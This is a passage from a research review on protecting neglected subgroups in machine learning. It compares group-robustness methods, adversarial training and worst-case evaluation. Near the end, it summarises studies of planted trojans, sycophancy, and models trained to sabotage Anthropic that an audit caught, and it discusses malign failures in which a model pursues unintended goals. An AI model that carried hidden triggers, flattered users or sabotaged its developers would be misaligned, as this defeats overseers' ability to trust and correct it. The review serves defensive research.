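| ERM | 69.1% | 69.1% | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.5% | 75.5% | 60.2% | 62.2% |
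| Just Train Twice | 71.2% | 86.7% | 48.3% | 81.1% |
| MARLA | 90.1% | 90.7% | 82.8% | 85.0% |

Just Train Twice performs far better than ERM on both datasets when the groups are fully known. When nothing is known about the groups, it is 2 points better than ERM on Waterbirds but 9 points worse on the celebrity photographs.

However, its two sets of scores come from different experiments. Liu and colleagues published the complete-knowledge scores with the method in 2021. The no-knowledge scores exactly match those Yang and colleagues got in 2023 when they reran the method with their own code. Yang and colleagues also ran it with group labels available, and Park and colleagues quote those results, so readers can separate the effect of the labels from everything else that changed.

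| Just Train Twice | Waterbirds | Celebrity photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, with group labels for tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| 2023 rerun, with group labels | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| 2023 rerun, without group labels | 71.2% | 48.3% |

On Waterbirds, the missing labels account for 0.8 of the 15.5 points lost. On the celebrity photographs, they account for about 22 of the 33 points lost, but this split is rough because the 70.0% figure varied by 10 points between runs.

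The rest of the loss is probably due to tuning. Park and colleagues list search ranges that follow the 2023 protocol. These include the learning rate, λ and the length of the first round of training, but not the penalty on large parameters that Liu and colleagues relied on for Waterbirds. So Just Train Twice seems to need careful tuning as well as labels to tune with, and an overseer without labels could not tell that the tuning had gone wrong.

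CVaR DRO's scores drop little without labels, but they were also lower to begin with. CVaR DRO does better than ERM on both image datasets but much worse on the sentence pairs, where it scores 48.2% and ERM scores 66.4%.

Without group labels, MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of the seven datasets and was within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. Diverse Prototypical Ensembles, a 2025 method, was the closest to it on several datasets. It replaces the last layer with many small classifiers that each compare an image or text with learned prototypes. MARLA led it by 0.9 points on the celebrity photographs, 1.7 on the online comments and 0.4 on the sentence pairs, and trailed it by 0.9 on Waterbirds. These gaps are small for averages of three runs, so the two methods are close.

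MARLA's settings still need some scrutiny. Gourabathina and colleagues tried only two values of γ for Waterbirds, 7.5 and 8.5, but tried values from 500 to 5,000 for the online comments. They explain that the right scale depends on how the ERM model's confidence is distributed, which an overseer can measure without group labels. But getting from that distribution to a range as narrow as 7.5 to 8.5 would take some judgment. Worst-group accuracy changed by less than 2 to 3 points across the values they tried, so a moderately wrong choice may do little harm.

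A control experiment gives mixed support for the idea that MARLA works by selecting the right feature directions. Replacing those directions with random ones reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 90.1% to 64.7%, below ERM. On MIMIC-IV, a set of hospital records, it reduced accuracy only from 78.2% to 77.0%, compared with 72.1% for ERM. Most of the gain over ERM on those records therefore did not depend on finding the right directions.

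### Choosing a model by its worst class

Both groups of researchers relied on worst-class accuracy because an overseer always has class labels. Yang and colleagues tested how well worst-class accuracy works as a rule for deciding when to stop training. On six datasets, they compared the model that each rule selects with the model with the highest worst-group accuracy. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule loses. CheXpert is a large collection of chest X-rays from Stanford.

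| Choose the model with | Average of six datasets | Celebrity photographs | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest accuracy on the worst class | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| The highest average of the class accuracies | 2.7 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| The highest AUC | 8.4 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| The highest overall accuracy | 15.0 | 18.6 | 30.9 |

An overseer without group labels should therefore avoid selecting by overall accuracy. Worst-class accuracy costs nothing extra and recovers most of the difference.

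I expect it to work less well for a rare group within a class, though, because accuracy on a class is itself an average.

Suppose a model correctly classifies 99% of waterbirds on water but only 20% of those on land. If the two groups appear in the same proportions as in the training set, its accuracy on all waterbirds is 95%, which almost completely hides the failure on land.

The Waterbirds validation set, however, has as many waterbirds on land as on water, so the same model's accuracy on waterbirds would be 59.5%. Choosing a model by worst-class accuracy is then close to choosing it by worst-group accuracy. An overseer whose validation data were as skewed as the training data would probably get worse results than the no-knowledge scores on Waterbirds.

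The same balance probably explains Deep Feature Reweighting's surprisingly high score on Waterbirds. Without group labels, Yang and colleagues used this method to retrain the last layer on validation data with equal weight for each class. On Waterbirds, this also gives the two backgrounds equal weight within each class. The method scored 89.0%, while a similar method that retrains the last layer on class-balanced training data scored 76.3%. On the celebrity photographs, whose validation set nobody had rebalanced, the scores were much closer, at 73.7% and 69.6%.

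### Class balance did better than group-agnostic training

Yang and colleagues' 2023 benchmark is still the broadest comparison of these methods. They tried 16 random combinations of settings for each algorithm on each of 12 datasets, then reran the best combination three times, training over 10,000 models in total. The table shows the results without any group labels, including the number of datasets on which each method beat ERM by any margin.

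| Method | Average worst-group accuracy | Datasets on which it beat ERM |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.9% | |
| Learning from Failure | 52.9% | 2 |
| CVaR DRO | 57.8% | 5 |
| Just Train Twice | 60.1% | 7 |
| Group DRO, with classes as groups | 64.5% | 7 |
| Last layer retrained on class-balanced training data | 66.1% | 9 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting, balanced by class | 66.2% | 6 |

The three methods designed to find neglected cases without labels did about as well as ERM or worse, while balancing the classes did better. This comparison depends a good deal on one dataset, CheXpert, where retraining the last layer on balanced classes raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.6%. CheXpert accounts for 2.7 points of that method's 6.2-point lead over ERM.

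Yang and colleagues also tested which part of the network benefits from balanced training data. Balancing the data for only the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets with spurious correlations and 11.9 points on those with class imbalance, but did not raise it on datasets where some attribute was rare. On those datasets, balancing the data for the rest of the network raised it by 1.1 points. An overseer can get most of these improvements by retraining the last layer with class labels. But class balance does not specifically help a rare group inside a common class, such as landbirds on water.

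More varied pretraining data also helped. Worst-group accuracy rose consistently when Yang and colleagues pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet instead of the standard one, and rose again with a still larger set of photographs. Results for larger networks were mixed. On CheXpert, Gourabathina and colleagues found that ERM's worst-group accuracy was 24.6% with a 152-layer network, compared with 41.7% with the usual 50 layers. MARLA raised the larger network's score to 77.1%. On the sentence pairs, a larger language model did well under ERM, at 73.0%, and Just Train Twice lowered its score to 68.9%.

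### When worst-group accuracy misleads

Gourabathina and colleagues also ran the methods on two sets of hospital records. GRACE is an international registry of 22,404 patients with acute coronary disease, used here to predict who will die in hospital. MIMIC-IV covers 431,231 cases from a hospital in Boston. The groups are combinations of age and sex in GRACE and of race and gender in MIMIC-IV. These are the worst-group accuracies when the methods are run without group labels.

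| Method | GRACE | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.3% | 72.1% |
| CVaR DRO | 88.7% | 38.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 67.2% | 72.1% |
| Automatic Feature Reweighting | 52.7% | 74.2% |
| MARLA | 94.2% | 78.2% |

Several methods appear to do serious harm here, but ERM's scores are less impressive than they look. Only 3.9% of the GRACE test patients died, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would be 96.1% accurate and would also score well on each combination of age and sex. ERM's average accuracy on MIMIC-IV, 80.0%, equals the share of patients who did not return to hospital within 30 days, which suggests the model predicted no return for nearly everyone.

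The paper's appendix reports other measures for GRACE, which make it possible to estimate how many of the 173 deaths each model found.

| Method | Deaths found | False alarms among 4,309 survivors | Accuracy, worst age and sex group | The same, with deaths and survivors scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 4 | 6 | 92.5% | 1.3% |
| Resampling to balance classes | 119 | 805 | 71.8% | 62.4% |
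| MARLA | 135 | 374 | 81.6% | 72.2% |

ERM missed nearly every death but had the highest worst-group accuracy of the three. A method might score lower than ERM on this measure because it identifies more of the patients who will die. Worst-group accuracy is informative only if each group contains a single outcome, as in Waterbirds, where each group contains one kind of bird.

These clinical results also have inconsistencies. The appendix gives MARLA a worst-group accuracy of 81.6% on GRACE, not 94.2%, and gives Just Train Twice the same scores as ERM, not 67.2%. MARLA's balanced accuracy is reported as 77.1%, but it should be the average of its accuracies on deaths and survivors, which is 84.7%. MARLA comes first in both sets of results, so it may well be the best of these methods on the hospital data, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The apparent collapse of Just Train Twice on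 GRACE is not reliable evidence about the method.

However, the resampled model raised 924 alarms to find 119 deaths, a precision of only 13%. Yang and colleagues found that this trade-off is common. Among the models they trained, those with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on the class where precision was worst, and the relation was nearly linear on representative datasets.

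Worst-group accuracy usually measures how many members of a rare class a model finds. The easiest way to find more is to predict that class more often, which adds false alarms. These are easier to justify when they lead to a second look at an X-ray than when they lead to an unnecessary operation. Average accuracy can fall as well. On CheXpert, MARLA raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.3% but lowered average accuracy from 88.6% to 79.6%.

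An earlier clinical study reached a more pessimistic conclusion, even though its methods had group labels. In *A Comparison of Approaches to Improve Worst-Case Predictive Model Performance over Patient Subpopulations*, Pfohl and colleagues (2021) predicted deaths, long stays and readmissions from hospital records. With relatively few exceptions, neither DRO nor any other approach they tried did better for each patient group than ordinary training on all the data. They concluded that improving on ordinary training may require more data or a less noisy prediction problem.

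### When overseers know some of the groups

Most overseers have partial knowledge of the relevant groups. A hospital may record sex and age but not disease subtype, and the relevant groups can change. Gourabathina and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, where the groups shifted with new variants, vaccination, previous infections and treatment.

The partial-knowledge test simulates incomplete knowledge of the groups by revealing one attribute and testing on more. For CheXpert, the known attribute is either race or gender, and the test covers all 12 combinations of race, gender and diagnosis. For the online comments, the known attribute is whether a comment mentions one identity, such as Muslims, and the test covers eight identities. MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy in six of nine such tests.

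Knowing one attribute did not seem to help on CheXpert. The table shows the partial-knowledge results for race beside those for the other two conditions. When no groups are listed, Group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting use the two diagnoses as groups.

| Method | No groups listed | Race known | Race and gender known |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 41.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| CVaR DRO | 50.2% | 37.1% | 50.2% |
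| Just Train Twice | 60.4% | 58.7% | 60.4% |
| Group DRO | 74.7% | 69.6% | 74.5% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 75.8% | 63.9% | 71.7% |
| MARLA | 75.3% | 73.4% | 75.2% |

The drop in the middle column may not be real. Except for ERM and MARLA, the scores in that column varied by 8 to 18 points between runs, and they come from newer experiments than most of the others. But there is no evidence here that a partial list is better than class labels alone.

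On the online comments, methods that used the partial list did much better than ERM, which scored 48.0%. Group DRO scored 66.7% when the known identity was Black, 62.9% when it was LGBTQ and 63.3% when it was Muslim. Retraining the last layer with balanced classes scored 62% to 63% without using identities in training, so most of the improvement seems to come from balancing toxic and harmless comments, with the choice of identity adding at most a few points. Automatic Feature Reweighting scored about 38%, worse than ERM, although it used the same validation labels to choose its settings.

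### Groups that make the problem worse

Balancing the groups on an overseer's partial list may do harm. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) kept the mitigation methods the same and varied how the groups were defined, using coarse groups, fine groups, combinations of attributes and groups with some wrong labels. The choice of definition had a large effect on the results, and some definitions led to worse outcomes than no intervention.

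This can happen on Waterbirds. A model that looks only at the background correctly classifies 98% of the birds on land and 85% of those on water. An overseer who had recorded only the background would notice this gap and might give the two backgrounds equal total weight. The table shows the effects of doing so and of two other ways to balance the training data.

| What has equal total weight | Share of weight for waterbirds on land | Weighted accuracy of a background-only classifier |
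|---|---|---|
| Every image (ERM) | 1.2% | 95.0% |
| The two backgrounds | 0.8% | 91.8% |
| The two kinds of bird | 2.5% | 95.0% |
| All four combinations | 25.0% | 50.0% |

Balancing the backgrounds lowers the weight on the most neglected group, waterbirds on land, by a third, because they share their background with the 3,498 landbirds on land. Predicting the kind of bird from the background also remains highly accurate on the weighted data. Balancing removes the advantage of this shortcut only when the groups are defined by both the background and the kind of bird.

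The 2025 paper similarly concludes that a performance gap between two groups is not enough reason to use those groups for mitigation. Sometimes the best way to improve fairness for one set of groups is to train with a different set. An overseer therefore needs some idea of why the model fails, as well as who is affected, before balancing any groups.

### How much the benchmarks can show

The 12 datasets in the 2023 benchmark cover photographs, text and medical data. In the nine datasets where every listed group has training examples, the smallest group makes up between 0.2% and 8.6% of the data. Its size ranges from 56 images in Waterbirds to 7,846 in a set of chest X-rays. The benchmark results are therefore weak evidence of how the methods would perform on a group that makes up one case in 10,000. In the celebrity photographs, such a group would have about 16 training images, and a first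 model would probably make many more mistakes on other images than on those 16.

The lists of groups are also short, with four groups in Waterbirds and only 16 in the partial-knowledge test on online comments. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they considered one attribute at a time, although suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another. They also did not examine wrong labels, which can cause methods that rely on high loss to fail.

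A more basic limitation is that researchers can report accuracy only on groups that someone has named. Even in a no-knowledge experiment, they need group labels to judge whether the method worked. Other researchers then build on the methods that did well on the same few groups, so methods could steadily improve at handling backgrounds, gender and negation words without improving at anything else.

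MARLA's 75.3% on CheXpert is its lowest accuracy among 12 combinations of race, gender and diagnosis. Accuracy could be much lower for patients with an untreated collapsed lung, or for any other group that cuts across those categories. The partial-knowledge tests are closer to an overseer's real situation because they score models on groups that were not used to choose the settings. But those hidden groups are still defined by attributes that someone had thought to record.

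## What can protect cases that are missing from the training data?

The methods compared so far change how much each training example counts, so they cannot help a group that has no examples. To protect such a group, an overseer has to add something the labeled data do not contain, such as an assumption about how new cases will differ from old ones, unlabeled inputs from actual use, or a search for inputs that make the model fail.

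### Why reweighting cannot reach an absent group

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes training images in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. One classifier could rely on the animal and another on the background. Both would label every training image correctly, so reweighting those images cannot favor one classifier over the other. They differ only on images missing from the data, such as a cow in the desert.

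The CVaR and chi-square versions of DRO also cannot protect cases that are missing from the training data. Both restrict the ratio of a distribution's density to the training density, and that ratio is infinite for any case with zero density in training. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, point out that in practice these methods can only reweight the examples someone has collected.

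Training may therefore be unable to protect a group even if it exists in the population. If the group makes up one case in 10,000, a random dataset the size of the Waterbirds training set (4,795 images) has a 62% chance of containing none of its members. In that case, the CVaR bound still covers the group in principle, but the model has no examples of it to learn from.

The 2023 benchmark of Yang and colleagues includes three image datasets in which some attribute values appear only in the test data. In Living17, for example, the test data include animal subtypes that are missing from the training data. The table shows worst-group accuracy when no group labels are available.

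| Method | ImageNet backgrounds | NICO++ | Living17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.8% | 35.0% | 27.7% |
| CVaR DRO | 74.8% | 27.8% | 27.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 77.0% | 30.6% | 28.3% |
| Learning from Failure | 70.1% | 28.8% | 26.4% |
| Group DRO, with classes as groups | 76.4% | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| Last layer retrained on class-balanced data | 78.2% | 33.3% | 31.1% |

No method in the table beats ERM on all three datasets, and ERM's score on NICO++ varied by about 4 points between runs. When Yang and colleagues balanced the training data for either the last layer or the rest of the network, average worst-group accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

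### Letting known cases move a limited distance

One way past this limit is to let the uncertainty set cover new inputs. The Wasserstein distance, from optimal transport, measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Moving probability from a training case to an input absent from the data adds a finite amount to this distance, so a set of distributions within some Wasserstein distance of the training data can include ones that give probability to inputs nobody collected.

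Jo and colleagues use a version of DRO in which each example can move by at most a radius ε. They measure distance between the features that enter a network's last layer and forbid moves that change the label. The model then trains on each example as if its features had moved to the worst point within the radius. Suppose a two-class model has a linear last layer with weights w. A move of ε can lower the score for the right class by at most ε times the length of w. If ε is 0.5 and the length is 2, an example needs a score of at least 1 to avoid crossing the boundary at zero.

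Training a classifier to handle shifts of known examples within a set radius protects only cases near those examples, and which cases are near depends on the network's features. If the features mostly describe the background, a cow in the desert lies among the camels. A radius large enough to move a grassland cow there would also let camels move to where the grassland cows are, and no classifier could then get both right.

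Jo and colleagues combine this idea with Group DRO, so that the proportions of listed groups can change and so can the cases within each group. Their hierarchical method minimizes

max over g of E_g[ max over ‖z′ − z(x)‖ ≤ ε_g of ℓ(z′, y) ], with ε_g = ε/√n_g,

where z(x) is the list of features for input x, z′ is the moved version, and n_g is the number of training examples in group g. Small groups get a larger radius because their few examples are less likely to represent the group well. In Waterbirds, the radius for the 56 waterbirds on land is 7.9 times that for the 3,498 landbirds on land. At each training step, the algorithm moves an example's features in the direction that raises the loss, pulls them back if they have left the radius, and then updates the group weights and the model.

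To test the method, Jo and colleagues changed the appearance of the smallest or most neglected group between training and test. The waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in the test. Blond men never wore glasses in training and always wore them in the test. One group of colored digits was upright in training and rotated 90 degrees in the test.

| Worst-group accuracy | Rotated digits | Seabirds on land | Blond men with glasses |
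|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer retrained on group-balanced training data | 28.0% | 89.2% | 50.3% |
| Group DRO | 65.9% | 91.7% | 59.8% |
| Hierarchical DRO | 71.8% | 93.7% | 72.1% |

On the ordinary celebrity photographs, Group DRO scored 89.3% and the hierarchical method 90.4%. With glasses, the score therefore fell by about 30 points for Group DRO and about 18 for the hierarchical method. The smaller drop is a real benefit for a group with no training examples, although the training data presumably included people with glasses in the other groups. The gain on rotated digits is less certain, since Group DRO's score varied by 8 points between runs.

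An overseer still has to list the original groups and choose ε. Jo and colleagues offer a heuristic for choosing ε and report that a broad range of values works. But nobody can say in advance how far a new treatment will move an X-ray in a space of 2,048 features, so the overseer cannot tell whether the chosen ε is large enough to cover that shift.

### Covering every spread-out distribution

*Generalizing to any diverse distribution* (Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues, 2024) uses a domain, the full range of inputs a model might receive, instead of a distance from known cases. Its distributionally diverse risk is the highest expected loss over all distributions on the domain whose entropy is at most γ below the maximum. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and is highest for the uniform distribution. For example, a distribution spread evenly over a tenth of the domain has an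 entropy ln 10 ≈ 2.3 below the maximum.

If a classifier can reach the same error rate on any training distribution, training on the uniform one provably gives the best worst-case result. A classifier with a low error rate on a lopsided distribution can still fail across a large region of the domain that the distribution rarely samples. On a uniform distribution, the share of the domain where it fails can be no larger than the error rate. The proof does not account for any tendency the model has to learn some rules more easily than others.

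If r is the error rate on the uniform distribution, the distributionally diverse risk is at most the smaller of

(γ + ln 2) / (−ln r) and r + √(γ/2).

With γ = ln 10, the bound on the worst-case error rate is 65% when the error rate is 1%, 43% when it is 0.1%, and 33% when it is 0.01%. A sharper proof would hardly lower these figures. If the model fails on 1% of the domain, for example, a distribution can put 64% of its probability on that part, spread the rest evenly elsewhere, and still meet the entropy requirement.

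The bound is useful only if r is below e^(−γ), which quickly becomes a strict condition as groups get narrower. If a group covers only half the usual range of each of ten independent features, it occupies about a thousandth of the domain (1/1,024), so r has to be below roughly 0.1%. Loukas and colleagues found the bound informative in simulations on a two-dimensional square, but they warn that it weakens in high dimensions unless the distributions in use are very diverse.

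Because training data are rarely uniform, one method estimates how dense the data are around each example and weights the example by the inverse of that density. This helped models recognize animals in photographs from wildlife cameras that were not represented in the training data. The score, which combines precision and recall and is averaged over species, rose from 31.0 with empirical risk minimization (ERM) to 35.5 with the best variant of the method. But like other weights, these cannot supply examples where the training data have none. In a test on satellite images from new countries, many images lay outside the range of the training data. In the subpopulation where predictions were worse, the correlation between predicted and actual wealth was 0.45 with ERM and 0.44 with the basic version of the weights.

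They also argue for changing a pretrained model as little as possible and prove that the diverse risk is at most the training error plus twice the distance between the model's random distributions before and after fine-tuning. However, the proof requires the original model to give every label the same probability on every input. Such a model does no better than guessing, and reducing its error by any amount increases the distance by at least that amount, so the bound cannot fall below the error rate of guessing. The advice may still be good, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

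With this approach, an overseer specifies a domain that contains the missing cases and ideally provides labeled examples from all over it. This is feasible for a table of ages and blood pressures. But for X-rays, a uniform sample over all possible pixel values would be noise, and to restrict the domain to realistic X-rays, the overseer has to know what future ones could look like.

### Training models to disagree on unlabeled inputs

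An overseer who has inputs from actual use can rely less on guesses about them, even if nobody has labeled them. Diversify and Disambiguate, the method of Lee and colleagues, trains one network with several output layers, called heads. Every head has to fit the labeled training data, but a penalty discourages the heads from giving related answers on the unlabeled inputs:

Σᵢ CE(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ R(fᵢ)

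CE(fᵢ) is the cross-entropy loss of head i on the labeled data. I(fᵢ, fⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabeled inputs, which is zero if knowing one answer doesn't help predict the other. R keeps a head from giving nearly everything the same label. The method penalizes mutual information instead of simply rewarding disagreement, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another would depend on the same features.

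In the cow and camel example, one head can learn the animal and another the background. A person then labels the few inputs on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that is most accurate on them. Labeling one image of a cow in the desert could be enough to choose between the two heads.

Lee and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds with both mismatched groups removed from the training data, so a model could get every training image right from the background alone. With two heads and 16 requested labels, worst-group accuracy was 82.4%. An ordinary pair of models reached 34.8%, or 36.0% with the same selection step. Choosing between models therefore helps only if one of them has learned the right feature. With just four labels, the method did better than two fine-tuning methods that used 128 labels each.

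The unlabeled images in this test came from the balanced Waterbirds validation set, where the outputs of a perfect bird classifier and a perfect background classifier have no mutual information. This suits the method unusually well. If the unlabeled data had the training set's proportions, the two outputs would share 0.54 bits out of a possible 0.78, and the penalty would push the heads away from this pair of classifiers. The method may therefore miss a shortcut whose exceptions are rare among the unlabeled inputs.

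It also did less well on the ordinary celebrity photographs, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. Just Train Twice scored much higher when researchers tuned it with group labels, but only 40.6% when they tuned it on average accuracy.

An overseer does not have to name the group or specify a distance. But the unlabeled inputs must contain the missing cases, so the method can help only with groups that are present in the data without labels. A hospital could collect such inputs from a trial in which the model's output does not affect treatment, but it could not collect them for a new disease that no one has encountered yet.

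### Searching for failures on purpose

Developers can construct missing cases instead of waiting for them to appear. In adversarial training, an adversary, either a person or a program, searches for inputs on which the model fails, and the model is then trained on them. This can produce examples of a group that has none in the training data, provided the search covers that group.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued for combining adversarial training with verification and transparency, two other methods for achieving good worst-case performance. Verification means trying to prove that no input makes the model misbehave. It requires a precise definition of misbehavior, and proofs about large networks are very hard. Transparency means examining a model's internal computation for signs of how it could fail, which might direct the adversary to inputs it would otherwise miss.

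A search that finds no failures does not show that none exist. Christiano gives a hypothetical example in which the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. A year of searching would then find about two dozen failures, and a second year only one more, but the variety of real use could still expose many others.

Christiano bases his hopes for worst-case guarantees on a distinction between benign and malign failures. In a benign failure, the model handles something new badly. In a malign failure, it remains competent but works toward a goal that nobody intended. Christiano does not think it is possible to eliminate every benign failure, but malign ones may be easier to find. The model's competence comes from training, so the computation behind a malign failure should also be active on ordinary training data. Those data could still lack the condition that triggers the failure, so he wants to examine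 the computation as well as the outputs.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried adversarial training in a project that Christiano had proposed, described in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. A language model continued short stories, and a classifier had to block any continuation that injured a character. The classifier first trained on 166,210 labeled passages. Contractors then wrote passages with injuries that it failed to recognize (1,492 passages added), another language model paraphrased them (12,514), and contractors made further examples with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements (4,904). Each time, the researchers removed an equal number of the original passages.

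With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without it, the times were 20 and 44 minutes. Of 100,033 ordinary passages, 2,447 contained injuries, and each version of the classifier missed two or three of these. Adversarial training thus made failures harder to find without measurably changing how often they occurred in ordinary text.

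Later attacks by the team showed that the classifier still missed serious injuries. In about 40 minutes, one researcher wrote a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier put the probability of injury at 0.10%. The contractors had mostly produced borderline cases because their instructions rewarded low classifier scores, not severe injuries. The team also suspected that the classifier had learned to recognize the style of the attacks. The task also made benign failures more likely, since a small model could miss an injury by misunderstanding the text.

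In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) trained networks against an adversary that changes their internal representations instead of their inputs. These changes resemble the moves within a radius in hierarchical DRO. They used the method to remove trojans, which are hidden behaviors that someone has planted in a model, and to defend against kinds of attack left out of training, in both cases without examples that triggered the failures. An overseer no longer has to find inputs that cause a failure, but does have to limit how much the adversary can change the representations. If the limit is too tight, the adversary cannot reproduce the real failure, and if it is too loose, the adversary can make any model fail.

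### Automated searches and what people still supply

Programs now do much of the work that Ziegler and colleagues gave to contractors. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) describes language models trained by reinforcement learning to find inputs that produce a chosen behavior in another model, with success rates above 80%. Someone must first describe the behavior, either as an exact text or as a set of criteria.

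*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) automated the repair as well. The system starts from a single example of a language model's misbehavior. An agent proposes related kinds of request that might cause the same problem and generates 20 harmful and 20 harmless requests of each kind, building on what worked before. The system holds out some of the most different kinds for a final test, then repeatedly fine-tunes the model with different settings and data mixtures.

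One target was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. The 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5 had a failure rate of 5.3% on the kinds of sycophancy kept out of training. On a benchmark built by other researchers, its failure rate fell from 68.0% to 42.0%. The two tests may differ in difficulty, but the contrast suggests that a search can look nearly complete on its own test cases and still miss much of the problem. Zhang and colleagues' system also needs a person or an auditing tool to supply the first example, so it can extend a known failure to variants missing from the training data but does not start from an unrecognized one.

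Optimizing against several varied benchmarks seems to help. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods for ten named problems, including deception and sycophancy. For each problem, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks with different sources and framings. For all ten problems, the best method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents never saw. When the agents optimized a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. People still chose the problems and benchmarks.

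These results are consistent with *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which says that red-teaming (attacking a system to expose its weaknesses) regularly fails to find problems before deployment. The success of red-teaming depends heavily on the skill of the people doing it.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) offers some encouraging evidence about malign failures. A person working with an automated auditing agent examined five models, three of which had been trained to sabotage the AI company Anthropic. The audit identified all three and flagged neither of the others. However, the auditors were looking for a kind of behavior that someone had already thought of, and the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal it. A model that misbehaved only under a condition missing from both its training data and the audit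 would be much harder to catch.

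## Can failure on unnamed groups be measured before deployment?

An audit or attack that finds no failures does not show how often the model will fail in use, but overseers can estimate that rate from the model's results on a sample of cases. The calculation is simple if someone can recognize the group's members, though the sample may have to be enormous. Otherwise, overseers need a substitute for the list of members, such as a set of recorded variables or a class of rules to search through.

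### How many cases it takes

If a model fails on a share p of a group, the chance that it gets n independent members of the group all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a perfect result, with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A 1% bound therefore requires about 300 cases without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, which increases the requirement to about 470 cases. Testing many groups also requires more cases per group, because a model that often fails on one of them may pass that group's test by chance. For all the bounds to hold together with 95% confidence across 1,000 groups, the bound for a group with no failures is 9.9/n, so a 1% bound requires about 990 cases per group.

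Finding cases from a rare group is harder than doing the arithmetic to estimate its failure rate. If a group makes up one case in 10,000, an overseer needs about 3 million random cases to get 300 members, and someone has to identify them.

A low enough average error on the whole sample would make this unnecessary, because it would limit the error on every group of that size, but few models are that accurate. A model with an average error of 0.1% would make about 3,000 mistakes in the sample, ten times the number of group members, so it could be failing on every one of them. Someone would then have to look for group members among the mistakes, which is far less work than sorting 3 million cases but still requires knowing what to look for. Wrong labels in the test data would add more apparent mistakes to check.

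### The worst group that recorded variables can define

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, replace the list of groups with a list of variables. The overseer chooses recorded variables Z, such as age, race and scanner type, and a minimum group size α. Let μ(Z) be the model's average loss on cases with the same values of Z. The quantity to estimate is

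W_α = max over Q of E_Q[μ(Z)],

where Q ranges over all groups that make up at least a share α of the population and differ from the rest only in their values of Z. This is the CVaR of μ(Z), the average over the worst α share of cases after averaging out everything that Z does not record. Duchi and colleagues tried to minimize a similar quantity in training. Measuring it for a finished model is easier, and works for networks of any size.

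Suppose Z is the hospital ward, and four equally large wards have error rates of 4%, 6%, 8% and 22%. The average is 10%. At α = 25% the worst-case error is 22%, and at α = 50% it is 15%, the average of the two worst wards. An overseer can also start from the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest group size at which the worst-case loss stays within that limit. Li and colleagues call this size α* and use it as a certificate of robustness. If 15% error is acceptable, α* is 50% here, which is a poor certificate because it covers only groups that contain at least half the patients.

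With many variables, hardly any two cases have the same values, so μ(Z) has to be estimated:

1. Split the test data in two and train a second model on one part to predict the first model's loss from Z.
2. In the other part, select the α share of cases with the highest predicted loss.
3. Average the predicted losses of the selected cases, then add the average difference between their actual and predicted losses.

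The correction in step 3 makes the result close to the actual average loss on the selected cases. Li and colleagues prove that with enough data the error of this estimate shrinks like 1/√n, even if the second model improves more slowly, and they derive confidence intervals. The theorem assumes that the second model's predictions become accurate for all values of Z. If that model fails to capture a pattern, it selects the wrong cases. The estimate is then the loss on another group of the same size, which can't be higher than the loss on the worst group, so these mistakes make the first model look safer than it is. A further theorem for finite samples allows for them, but it multiplies a measure of the second model's error by 2/α, which is 200 for groups of 1%.

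Their medical example concerns warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose can differ by a factor of ten between patients. They compared four models that predict the dose, using data on 4,788 patients. The usual linear model did about as well as the more complex ones, even on the worst 5% of patients. But for all four, the loss on that 5% was as much as six times the average. Part of the gap may be noise, because Z doesn't determine the right dose.

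A second experiment tested whether the measure helps choose between models. Four networks classified land use in satellite images, and three of them had the same accuracy on images taken up to 2013. An overseer going by average loss would have chosen the one trained with IRM. But when Z was the region, year, cloud cover and other metadata, a network based on CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, had clearly the lowest worst-case loss. Li and colleagues then looked at images from 2016 to 2018.

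| Network | Average loss, to 2013 | Accuracy, to 2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 2.78 | 61% | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet, ERM | 2.78 | 61% | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet, IRM | 2.44 | 59% | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 61% | 53% | 31% |

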